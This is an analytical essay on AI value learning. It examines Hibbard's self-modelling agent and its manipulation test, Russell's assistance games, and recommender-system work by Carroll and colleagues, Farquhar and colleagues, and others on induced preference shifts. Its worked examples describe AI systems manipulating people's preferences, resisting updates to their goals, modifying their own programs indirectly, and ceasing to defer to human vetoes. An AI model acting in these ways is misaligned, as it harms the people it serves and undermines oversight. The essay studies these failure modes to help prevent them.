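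Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) bases a general proposal for AI on this kind of uncertainty. Hibbard (2019), in *“Human Compatible” and “Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors”*, lists its three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard thinks the book vindicates his own 2012 design, which also maximises people's modelled ratings, starts with no knowledge of them and learns from interaction. Both want people to look at possible futures before judging them. Russell suggests using films for this, while Hibbard's design uses interactive displays. Hibbard admits that his 2012 paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning.

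The comparison is fair but leaves out a difference in how the two machines handle uncertainty. Russell advises always giving every logically possible preference some probability. Hibbard replies that his agent does this through Bayesian logic. However, his learning agent gives the acting agent only the most probable model of the world, so the acting agent ignores other models in which people want something else. Until the model is relearned, the acting agent has less reason than Russell's machine to ask before it acts.

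Hibbard also reports Russell's warning against using AI to engineer people's preferences, and wholeheartedly agrees with it. He is interested in how people today would rate futures in which their values have changed. The rules of an assistance game don't cover this case, because the 2016 definition keeps the reward parameter θ fixed.

### When the preference can move

Suppose Mina's tastes can change, and the robot can reliably persuade her to prefer soup, with a penalty of 2 for doing so. Its best plan depends on which of her preferences the designers tell it to serve.

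| Robot's plan | Value by her original preference | Value by her preference at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| serve soup without asking | 5 | 5 |
| ask, then serve what she prefers | 7 | 7 |
| persuade her to prefer soup, then serve it | 3 | 8 |

Persuasion is the worst plan by her original preference, because half the time the robot would talk her out of a curry she wanted, but it is the best plan by her preference at dinner. The robot is still uncertain about what she likes and still shares her reward, but it can now remove that uncertainty by talking her into a particular preference. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a process that learns her preference at dinner is riggable.

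Treating θ as fixed when it actually changes causes other errors. Suppose the robot assumes that Mina picks her favourite dish nine times out of ten. Each choice of curry then multiplies the odds that she prefers curry by nine. If she chooses curry for ten evenings and then comes to prefer soup, it takes ten evenings of soup to bring the odds back to even. If the robot caused the switch by serving soup all winter, it will also treat her new habit as evidence that she had liked soup all along, and it will have no record that it influenced her.

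Recent research has done more to make assistance games larger and easier to solve than to let θ, the human's reward parameters, change. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier versions as having about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. It scales the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. The human's policy in that environment depends on the state of the world and on θ, but the model has no rule by which the assistant could change θ.

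In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's belief about the objective changes over time. Because the robot may act on that belief, the human's best action also depends on it. The human can choose an action partly to teach the robot, so in this game the human steers the robot rather than the reverse.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a human who interact repeatedly while the human holds private information about preferences or objectives. It measures success by comparing their total reward with a set fraction of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. This is a sensible test of cooperation, but we couldn't tell from a high total reward whether the assistant had shaped what the human wanted.

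To let θ change, designers would need a rule for how it changes and a decision about whose θ counts at each step. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues can include both, but deciding whose θ counts raises all the problems of Bob and Derek again. A robot that is uncertain about a preference has a reason to learn it only if the robot can't choose what it will find.

### Inferring values from imperfect behaviour

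Even if the agent steers nothing and nobody's values change, behaviour may not reveal what people value. If Leo watches videos until two in the morning and is exhausted the next day, he may value the videos more than the sleep, or he may value the sleep more and have poor self-control. It is also possible, though absurd, that he hates the videos and reliably does whatever is worst by his own standards. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and watching him for another year wouldn't show which is right if they predict that year's behaviour equally well.

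Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior isn't enough to identify their preferences. In Leo's case, the simplest explanation is probably that he wants to do exactly what he does. The explanation most people would find sensible is more complicated, because it needs an account of temptation and regret. The absurd explanation is nearly as simple as the first, since it only reverses both his preferences and his way of choosing. A machine that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that Leo never makes mistakes, or that all his choices are mistakes.

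More data won't solve this problem. *What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether a machine could infer someone's values with unlimited computing power and data. With those resources, researchers could put the person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do, but this would only produce more behaviour to interpret.

A person's behaviour can leave their values ambiguous even when they make no mistakes. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) constructs two utility functions that fit the same demonstrations perfectly but differ in the utility of a return of 1, which the demonstrations don't determine. In a new problem, one policy yields a return of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and another yields 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Under one function, a return of 1 has a utility of 0.9, so the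 second policy has the higher expected utility, 0.81 against 0.80. Under the other, a return of 1 has a utility of 0.8, so the first policy has the higher expected utility, 0.80 against 0.72.

One reply is that people infer each other's values all the time by relying on assumptions. Nobody seriously considers the absurd explanation of Leo. Designers could likewise build in the assumption that people seldom act directly against their own interests, or that a considered complaint the next morning counts for more than a click at midnight. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to model which values depend on which others relies on a further assumption, that human values have a rational structure. If Leo values doing his job well, and sleep helps him do it, he probably has some reason to value sleep. This seems the most promising reply, and it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue against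 inferring values without such assumptions. But the assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself, and a mistake in them would affect everything the machine learned.

Designers could also avoid committing to one theory of human error. A comment in the forum discussion *Formalize the meaning of "a value system for a physicalist agent"* suggests a cautious method that would work across a whole class of theories and guarantee some benefit even under the worst of them. But if the class includes both the theory that Leo always chooses what he values and the theory that he always chooses the opposite, any action that helps him under one harms him equally under the other. The most benefit the method can guarantee is then zero, and the machine does nothing. The designers must exclude the absurd theory themselves, so they still need an assumption about error, though a weaker one.

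The same commenter mentions designs that predict people without working out their values. A machine might imitate what a person would do, or take the actions that the person would approve of. The commenter expects that designing a reliable procedure of that kind would be much easier than solving cognitive science. Hibbard's design is similar, because it only has to predict the number that a modelled person would give. But an accurate prediction reproduces the person's mistakes. For example, a perfect model of a participant in the photograph experiment would also defend the face he had rejected.

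What a robot assumes about human error also affects whether it will let people overrule it. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to someone. If it goes ahead without asking, it expects a value of 2. If it lets the person veto the plan, and the person always judges correctly, it expects 5. If it believes the person judges wrongly 30 per cent of the time, it expects 2.6 with the veto. At 40 per cent, it expects only 1.8, so by its own estimate it does better to go ahead without asking. A robot that overestimates how often people are wrong will therefore stop deferring to them too early, and may then take their objections as further evidence of poor judgement.

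## How would a rule against changing people's values work?

Judging by people's values at one fixed date locks those values in. If the agent can't influence its goal at all, the goal also excludes whatever people come to value because the agent taught them well. Hibbard's final design tries to avoid both problems. The agent takes its ratings from people as they are at each step, and a separate rule gives the lowest possible score to actions that make people easier to please.

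The rule applies to an unusual kind of agent, which Hibbard calls self-modelling. The agent learns how valuable its past actions turned out to be and uses that experience to choose its next action.

### An agent that learns from its own scores

Hibbard introduced this agent in 2014, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, to deal with limited computing power. A machine should be able to determine whether more processors would help it. The usual calculation, which works forward through possible actions and observations, can't determine this, because the machine would have to use its present hardware to work out what it would conclude with better hardware. A self-modelling agent learns the answer from experience. Hibbard compares this to a 2013 study by D. R. Ferreira, which related a chess program's playing strength to how many moves ahead it searches. A programmer can use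 that relationship to predict how strong an improved program will be before building it.

At each step, the agent goes back over its record and scores every past action by how people rate what followed. It then learns a model that predicts the scores from the actions, uses the model to predict a score for each action it could take next, and picks the action with the highest prediction. The score of the action at step *i*, calculated at the present step *t*, is

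S(i, l, k) = Σ γ^(j−i) · u(hₗ, hₖ, hⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summed from j = i to t.

The utility function is Hibbard's three-argument function, in which *l* is the date of the model, *k* is the date of the values, and hⱼ is the history that people judge. The division puts old and recent actions on the same scale. The score is a weighted average of the ratings since the action, multiplied by a constant factor that the examples below leave out.

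Hibbard argues that an agent's model of the world can include the agent and the model itself without being circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself. The forum post *World-models containing self-models* likewise argues that agents a computer can run seem able to learn about themselves along with everything else.

In a 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard compares his agent to the program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Both learn a function that gives the expected value of an action after a given history. The simplest version of the agent learns from actions and scores alone, which Hibbard likens to learning an Atari game without seeing the screen. A fuller version also uses the agent's observations.

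Designers can force the agent to take particular actions before it may choose freely, so that it learns what those actions do. Hibbard suggests doing this with self-improvement, self-protection and a special action that chooses at random. Choosing at random helps the agent against a rival that can predict it.

### Whose ratings go into the record

The designers still have to choose which date's values to use for each score. Suppose the agent acts once a year from 2031 and reviews its record at the end of 2035. It could score each action by the values people held just before that action, or it could score every action by the values people hold in 2035.

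| Year of the action | Events to rate | Raters if the date moves with the action | Raters if every action has the same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2031–2035 | people of 2030 | people of 2035 |
| 2033 | 2033–2035 | people of 2032 | people of 2035 |
| 2035 | 2035 | people of 2034 | people of 2035 |
| 2036 (a prediction) | the years to come | people of 2035 | people of 2035 |

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) presents this choice as a dilemma. If every action has the same date, the agent can't learn any connection between its actions and changes in its raters, so it has no reason to manipulate them. But the agent's definition also includes a regular update. A year later, the last column will read "people of 2036" throughout, while the agent has been choosing actions to suit the people of 2035, so it might try to remove the update.

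If the date moves with the action, the record already includes the updates. The model learns that people rate each action by the values they hold just before it, and it predicts the same for the next action. The agent has therefore learned the updating procedure as well as the values people held on one date. In the MIRI interview, Hibbard attributes the inconsistency to adding "special" actions that don't maximise utility to an agent that otherwise maximises it. He concludes that a self-modelling agent has nothing to resist, because its value function already includes the updates. But he says that moving dates also give the agent an incentive to change people.

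The argument about updates is only partly convincing. The agent no longer expects its raters to stay the same, but each score still uses one set of raters to judge everything that followed the action. Suppose the people of 2035 would rate the coming years at 0.4 if the agent adopted their successors' values, and at 0.9 if it somehow blocked the change. In the score for 2036, blocking the change gets the higher rating.

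The self-modelling agent can have a reason to prevent a change of goal, like the agent in Everitt and colleagues that plans ahead for one, because its record contains what it actually did after each update. It may never discover the advantage of blocking an update, since a record full of successful updates contains no example of a successful block. This is weaker protection than the agent having no reason to block updates.

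### Measuring a change in the raters

Hibbard's answer to the dilemma is to let the date move and add a test for manipulation. For the action at step *i* and any later step *n* up to the present, the agent calculates

δ(n) = S(i, i−1, n) − S(i, i−1, i−1).

This is the rating that people at step *n* give the events since the action, minus the rating that people just before the action give the same events. Both terms use the agent's model from before the action and differ only in the date of the values, so an improvement in the agent's model of the world can't explain the difference.

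In the city example, residents originally rate a future of worse health and lower expectations at 0.4. After the persuasion they rate it at 0.8, so δ is +0.4. If they rate the future with better hospitals at 0.7 both before and after the agent builds the hospitals, δ is 0.

Hibbard offers three conditions and leaves designers to choose one:

- Condition 1: δ(n) ≤ 0 at every step from *i* to *t*.
- Condition 2: Σ δ(n) ≤ 0.
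- Condition 3: Σ (n − i + 1) · δ(n) ≤ 0.

Condition 1 forbids any rise at any time, Condition 2 requires the average change to be zero or negative, and Condition 3 gives later steps more weight. If an action satisfies the chosen condition, it keeps the score S(i, i−1, i−1), which people gave as they were beforehand. Otherwise the agent records a score of 0. These two invented cases show how the conditions can give different results.

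| δ one, two and three steps into the record | Highest δ | Sum | Weighted sum | Conditions it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0, +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | only Condition 2 |
| +0.2, 0, −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | only Condition 3 |

The first case could be an exercise programme that people resent and then come to like. The second could be a craze that people later regret. Condition 2 allows the programme and penalises the craze, while Condition 3 does the reverse. Condition 1 penalises both.

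Hibbard describes Condition 3 as requiring that a line fitted to the differences not slope upward. This is correct only if the line must start at 0 just before the action, where δ is 0 by definition. For example, differences of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 are rising, but they meet the condition because people still rate the events lower than they did just before the action.

Condition 1 is the strictest, and small errors in the ratings could make it unworkable. If each comparison had an independent 1 per cent chance of coming out positive by accident, an innocent action would have about a 95 per cent chance of failing the condition within 300 steps. The other two conditions let errors cancel out, but they can also let real changes in people cancel out.

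The penalty doesn't depend on how much an action changes people's values, so an action that makes people slightly easier to please gets the same 0 as one that brainwashes them. The agent also records 0 for everything before it began to act, so it has to learn that those zeros have a different cause.

### Changes with other causes

Hibbard treats δ as the amount by which the action raised people's ratings by changing their values. But δ only compares people with their earlier selves, who can also be changed in the meantime by aging, arguments with friends, recessions and the agent's other actions.

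Suppose the original residents rate every year's events at 0.5. In its third year, the agent persuades them to expect less, and from then on they rate the same events at 0.8.

| Step | Action | Rating by people just before it | Rating by people at the end | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | ordinary work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | persuasion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
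| 4 | ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two actions fail all three conditions, as the persuasion does, because people were harder to please before those actions than at the end. The last two benefit from the persuasion and pass. With a longer record, the agent might be able to work out which action was responsible, but it can learn little about that from this one. The record would also look the same if a political campaign had changed the residents' minds while the agent was repairing roads.

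The rule can even give the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose residents rate life with a new park at 0.5 and would gradually come to rate it at 0.6 without any encouragement. If the agent leaves them alone, δ reaches +0.1 and its action scores 0. If it spreads rumours that spoil the park for them, they might rate the result at 0.45 by their original values and 0.4 by their later ones. δ is then −0.05, so the action keeps its score of 0.45, and the agent does better by spreading the rumours.

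Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing would avoid this result, but is harder because nobody observes the alternative.

### Welcome changes and harmful ones

The rule also penalises changes that people want. Suppose that adults who can't read rate a future with literacy classes and good libraries at 0.6, and at 0.8 once they have learned to read. They approved of the classes beforehand, but δ is +0.2, so teaching them scores 0. The agent would prefer any other permitted action with a positive score, even one that the adults rate at 0.1.

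This conflicts with Hibbard's hopes. He names education and the reduction of poverty as major causes of changing values, and expects an advanced AI that serves human values to provide both. He also predicts that people will then distinguish more sharply between desirable and undesirable outcomes. If educated people rate good outcomes higher than they used to, an agent that educates people and then serves them well will produce the increase that the rule penalises.

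Changes that lower ratings pass all three conditions. Derek the poet and the frightened water drinker both end up rating the result lower than they did beforehand, so δ is negative for both. The rule would also allow an agent to make people more fearful or envious, as long as they didn't become easier to satisfy.

Because δ combines everyone's ratings, changes in different people can cancel out. If the agent makes half the population rate events 0.3 higher and the other half 0.3 lower, a plain average shows no change. Deaths can also hide changes, because the dead count as 0. If ten people rate events at 0.5, two die of old age, and the agent persuades the other eight to rate the same events at 0.6, the average falls to 0.48. δ is then −0.02, so the agent passes the test even though it has made every survivor easier to please.

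### Results that change with time

An action can pass the test for years and then fail it. Under Condition 3, the exercise programme in the earlier example has weighted sums of −0.3, −0.3 and +0.3 after one, two and three steps, so it keeps its score for the first two steps and drops to 0 at the third. The craze has sums of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1, so it scores 0 for the first two steps and regains its score at the third. These calculations assume that the earlier differences stay fixed. In the full design, the agent recalculates those differences too, because each set of people has more events to rate, so even under Condition 1 an action that once failed can later pass.

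Some changes of result are reasonable, since people learn more about an action as its effects appear, but the agent has to act in the meantime. If a form of persuasion takes ten years to affect people's ratings, it will look harmless for nine years, and the agent could use it every year. The newest entries in the record are also the least informative, because they cover only a few events. The rule does eventually detect slow changes, since it compares people before an action with people at every later date.

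After the rule has identified a manipulative action, it doesn't forbid the agent to take a similar one. The agent only has a recorded score of 0 for the first action, and has to predict from it that similar actions will also score 0. Hibbard says this depends on how accurately the agent's model generalises from the past to the future. An agent that has learned not to lie to people may not expect a penalty for flattering them, or for choosing which of their friends' messages they see first.

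To teach the agent about a new kind of manipulation, designers would need examples of it. They could force the agent to manipulate people during its training, but that would cause the harm they want to prevent. Hibbard's book also proposes a simulated world for testing AI designs, and designers could perhaps use it to generate the examples. But the simulated people would have to respond to manipulation as real people do, and researchers would know least about how real people respond to methods nobody has tried.

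### Does the agent gain by changing its raters?

Hibbard added the rule because he thought moving dates would give the agent a reason to change people. His equations don't support this for the self-modelling agent. That agent scores an action by how people as they were beforehand would rate everything that follows, so changing them can't raise the score through their ratings. In the city example, the agent therefore builds the hospitals even without a penalty.

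The agent's later actions would score higher if it had persuaded the residents first. But it picks each action for that action's own predicted score, without adding the scores of later actions. It still considers long-term consequences, because each score covers everything that happens after the action.

An agent with a poor model could still go wrong. If it persuaded the residents every year, it would record 0.4 for the first year and 0.8 for each year after that, because the people giving the later ratings would already have been persuaded. A crude learner that only averaged the scores would rate persuasion above the hospitals' 0.7 from the fifth year. The penalty lowers only the first score, to 0, which delays the mistake until the ninth year.

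The incentive is much clearer in a second version of the design. Hibbard writes the rule into an ordinary utility function so that he can apply his proof that an ideal agent never replaces its own policy. If the chosen condition holds for every past action, the utility at each step is

u(hₜ) = u(hₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, hₜ),

and otherwise it is 0. This agent plans ahead and adds up utility over future steps. People at step 1 rate step 2, people at step 2 rate step 3, and so on, so an early action can change the people who rate all the later steps. Apart from the delay of one step, this is the real-time objective under which the AI gains by converting Bob.

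The table gives the city's undiscounted totals, on the assumption that the hospitals leave people's values unchanged and that persuasion works within one step.

| Steps | Hospitals | Persuasion without the rule | Persuasion with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0 |

Without the rule, persuasion becomes the better plan at the fifth step. Under the rule, one violation reduces the utility of every later step to 0 for as long as the violation lasts. That is a strong deterrent, but a successful literacy class would also reduce utility to 0. The same would happen if people's values changed on their own, so the agent would have a reason to prevent or reverse the change.

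Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a general weakness of penalties in systems that learn rewards from human feedback. An agent that corrupts the feedback may lose reward at first, but if it continues, it may eventually collect much more than it lost. They note that more short-sighted agents are probably safer but plan less well. The self-modelling agent avoids the weakness of penalties, at least in theory, because later scores can't make up for a low score now. It also avoids much of the planning problem, because each score includes long-term consequences.

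An engineer could easily lose this advantage by modeling the agent too closely on the Atari player. That program learns to collect points throughout a game. If people's current ratings replaced the points, the agent would seek the approval of people it had already changed, as in the version that plans ahead.

The self-modelling agent can still gain from changing people's behaviour, as Derek's assistant does, or from keeping their values as they are. Suppose the people of 2035 dislike what their successors will want. If the agent kept them from changing their minds, it would continue to serve their present values, and they would rate the following years highly. Everyone's ratings would stay the same, so δ would be 0. This version of the rule therefore mostly penalises changes the agent has little reason to make, and it allows some harmful changes that raise its score.

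### What Hibbard cannot prove

The proof that an ideal agent keeps its policy doesn't cover the self-modelling agent. That agent, like any real machine, has limited computing power and can be modified from outside. Hibbard adds that it doesn't evaluate actions by planning through its own future policy, and that it sometimes acts at random. He argues that designers can keep it from acting until its estimated errors are small enough, and can use substantial resources to protect it from outside changes.

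He also suggests leaving out any action that directly edits the agent's program. But he concedes that no simple filter could remove every indirect route, such as building another agent to do the editing. Safety therefore depends on the agent having no motive to change its program. He mainly argues that self-modification is less likely because the definition contains no built-in action that conflicts with what the agent has learned. The agent could still have a motive to keep its later values from changing, as the example of the people of 2035 suggests.

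Hibbard also cannot prove that the agent will avoid manipulation. In the 2015 paper, he finds such a proof hard to imagine and proposes estimating the probability that the agent's model will prevent actions that corrupt human values. He thinks practical AI will depend on statistical learning, so safety may also have to rest on levels of confidence. Everitt and colleagues make a related complaint that his 2012 work on the delusion box shows only for specific cases how model-based utility functions solve that problem.

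Hibbard considers his proposal's complexity a weakness and believes he has an ethical obligation to point it out. The proposal combines eight parts, including the three-argument utility function, the self-modelling agent and the test for changed raters, and he expects a design this complicated to contain errors.

Estimating the probability of failure would be useful only if the designers could recognise a failure. Checking the agent's predictions against the recorded scores would show them only how well it predicts which actions the rule will penalise. An agent that predicted every score correctly would still refuse to teach adults to read and would still encourage Derek to become a poet.

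## How can the agent's influence be told apart from change that would have happened anyway?

Hibbard's δ compares people with their earlier selves. It therefore counts the effects of a political campaign as the agent's influence, and leaves out any influence that keeps people from changing their minds. It is fairer to compare people who live alongside the agent with the people they would have become under the inaction policy, which always does nothing. The table below shows how residents rate the same events before the agent acts, after it acts, and in an imagined history in which it does nothing.

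| What happens | Before | After | After, had the agent done nothing | δ | Induced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent persuades residents to expect less | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| a political campaign persuades them | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 |
| a new park grows on them | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| the agent suppresses the campaign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |

The induced change is the "after" rating minus the rating in the next column. This measure does not attribute the campaign or the park to the agent, and it detects the suppression that δ missed.

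Nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so designers have to estimate it. They could run a randomized trial that withholds the agent from some residents, but the results would arrive only after the agent had begun to influence the others.

### Estimating preferences that nobody can see

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a new recommender's influence on users' preferences before it goes into use, from records of how users behaved under earlier recommenders. At each step the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one. The model represents an item *x* and a user's preferences *u* as vectors, and the item's value to that user is their dot product, u · x. The value is highest when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point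 in opposite directions.

The records contain lists and picks but no preferences. To get from one to the other, the method assumes a rule for how people choose:

P(x | list, u) ∝ (share of x in the list) · exp(β u · x)

The higher β is, the less random the user's picks are, and at high values they nearly always pick what they like best. A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts these into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the picks users actually made.

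To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program takes a user's history, draws a list from the new recommender, simulates the user's pick from that list, adds both the list and the pick to the history, and repeats the process. It averages the results over many simulated futures.

This still leaves out any influence the old recommender has already had. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from their later picks, and a third uses that estimate to predict what the user would want today if they had used a different recommender from the start.

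The method depends heavily on the choice rule, which determines whether Leo's click at midnight counts as a preference or a lapse. Carroll and colleagues also point out that different beliefs about someone's preferences can predict the same picks. In their simulation, the network estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation with full knowledge of how the users worked, even with a somewhat inaccurate choice rule. A less accurate rule also predicted picks less well, which would give designers some warning that the rule was inaccurate.

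### Penalising the change

The method also needs a baseline to represent inaction. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that selects items at random, and call the preferences users develop under it "natural". They use this baseline because the ideal comparison group, people who could directly access and absorb all content and had full control over how their own tastes developed, does not exist.

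They measure the distance between a user's actual preferences and the natural ones by the items the user picks:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(natural)]

This is the extra value that the user gets from those items because of the preferences the recommender has given them. A second distance, with the user's initial preferences in place of the natural ones, works the same way. The recommender's objective is the value of the picks to the user as they are (E), minus a penalty for each distance. If I and N are the values of the same picks by the initial and natural preferences, the objective becomes

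E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

A penalty on change therefore amounts to scoring the same picks by three versions of the user. The versions count equally when ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, and the experiments used equal weights.

The experiments used simulated users, because real people's preferences are not available to check the results against. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting around 130 degrees. At every step, users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and they overestimated how much future lists would resemble the current one. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose more consistently when their tastes lay in certain parts of the circle, so that a recommender could gain by moving them there. The networks learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

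The next table gives results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. "Short-sighted" recommenders considered only the current step, while "far-sighted" ones used reinforcement learning to plan over the whole interaction.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
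| far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender changed users' tastes and chose content that suited their new tastes but that they would have slightly disliked before. It pushed nearly everyone's tastes into one part of the circle. The penalty kept users much closer to their natural and initial tastes.

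The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is less impressive than it looks because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, a loss that the paper describes as slight but that few companies would accept willingly.

A company would also have to train and check its recommender with the learned model of its users, and Carroll and colleagues tested this too. The penalised recommender trained on the model scored a total of 15.52, almost as well as the one trained on the simulated users themselves. But the model greatly overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender did. It estimated a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and a value by natural preferences of +1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between them. But a company that had only the manipulative,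 unpenalised one to check would have wrongly concluded that its recommendations were good by its users' natural preferences.

### Judging by the values people would have had

Instead of mixing several versions of the user, a designer could let the natural version do all the judging. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote this natural-shifts objective in terms of their dynamic-reward model:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

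At each step, the formula considers every cognitive state θ that the person might have been in if the AI had done nothing, and weights each state's rating by that state's probability. In Hibbard's city, life in 2050 would be rated by the residents of 2050 as they would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent can't gain by making people easier to please, because its actions don't change the hypothetical residents whose ratings count.

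The objective also avoids some lock-in. It stops rewarding the therapy chatbot for encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns of its user, Charlie, at the point when he would have questioned them on his own.

It doesn't help Derek. Without the AI, he would keep his ambition to be a poet but never act on it, so the Derek who judges the AI has never lived as a poet and doesn't know he would hate it. The AI therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The recommender goes back to clickbait for a similar reason, because a user who has never received clickbait still trusts the recommendations. In both cases, living with the AI would have changed the judge's mind, but the judge hasn't had that experience.

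The starting point also matters. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, and would return to his natural state after one step if the AI did nothing. An AI that plans the whole interaction at the outset exposes him to conspiracy content once, to satisfy the preferences he has at the start, and then stops. An AI that replans at every step exposes him again each time, so he never recovers.

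### Forbidding any departure from natural change

The constrained objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, deals with these cases by brute force. The AI maximises the real-time objective, but may choose only policies π that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

The real-time objective is much less worrying under this condition, because the ratings come from the same people who would have been there anyway. The AI has to leave both Bob and Derek alone. The recommender correctly shows ordinary news.

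But the condition requires the two distributions to be identical, and very little useful help satisfies it. Teaching adults to read violates it, and so does recommending a novel that makes someone want to read more by the same author. An engineer could allow a small difference between the distributions, but would then have to decide how small, which brings back the problem of setting a penalty.

### Removing the reason to influence people

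A constraint on outcomes applies equally to deliberate and accidental influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), addresses only deliberate influence. It divides the world into an ordinary part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z, which is easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a reward for. Z might include people's political beliefs.

An ordinary agent scores an action *a* by the utility U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is whatever the delicate part becomes as a result of the action. The path-specific agent uses

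U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is what the delicate part would have become under a default action ā. It counts every effect of the action except those that pass through Z. Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how Z usually develops, or simply by holding Z at its present value. Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on what the agent does.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing them gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, and its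 objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

The natural-shifts objective replaces only the person who judges, while the path-specific objective also replaces the person who acts. The natural-shifts objective therefore still gives the AI a reason to frighten the man into drinking more water. A path-specific agent that treats his aims as delicate would calculate as if they never changed, so frightening him would appear to achieve nothing. The path-specific objective still doesn't protect Derek, because the agent would calculate as if his ambition lasted and would see only benefits in encouraging him.

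Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and became more loyal when the recommendations were good. All three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift in the simulation, and an accurate recommender narrowed users' tastes just by showing them the same topics repeatedly.

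Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. Political beliefs may be stable in this sense, since people already live with influences from many directions, but they may not be. If the content that most interests people with a certain outlook would also radicalise them, a recommender can radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues offer no way to prove stability and describe it as a matter of degree, to be judged on evidence.

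Designers must also decide what belongs to Z, which is partly an ethical decision, and they need a good simulator. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't separate the effects that pass through Z from other effects.

### A veto for every possible self

None of these proposals asks whether the person would be glad of the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test that does, which they call unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total rating that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give to everything that happens under policy π. The policy passes if

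EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the AI should pick one such that no other is better for at least one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

One advantage of this test is that each version of the person compares two policies on their own scale, so nobody has to decide whether converted Bob is happier than natural Bob or just uses bigger numbers. The test also allows some influence, such as the literacy classes, if adults who can't read prefer them to nothing and would still prefer them after learning to read. Finally, it rules out policies that some version of the person thinks are worse than having no AI. Every other objective in the 2024 paper can select such a policy.

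However, each version of Bob can veto any policy he rates below inaction. Natural Bob rates exposure at −100 and inaction at 10, so an AI that exposed him with probability p would give him an expected 10 − 110p for that step. This is below 10 for any p above zero, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure fails the test. Converted Bob loathes inaction, but he can't veto it, because the test only compares other policies with inaction.

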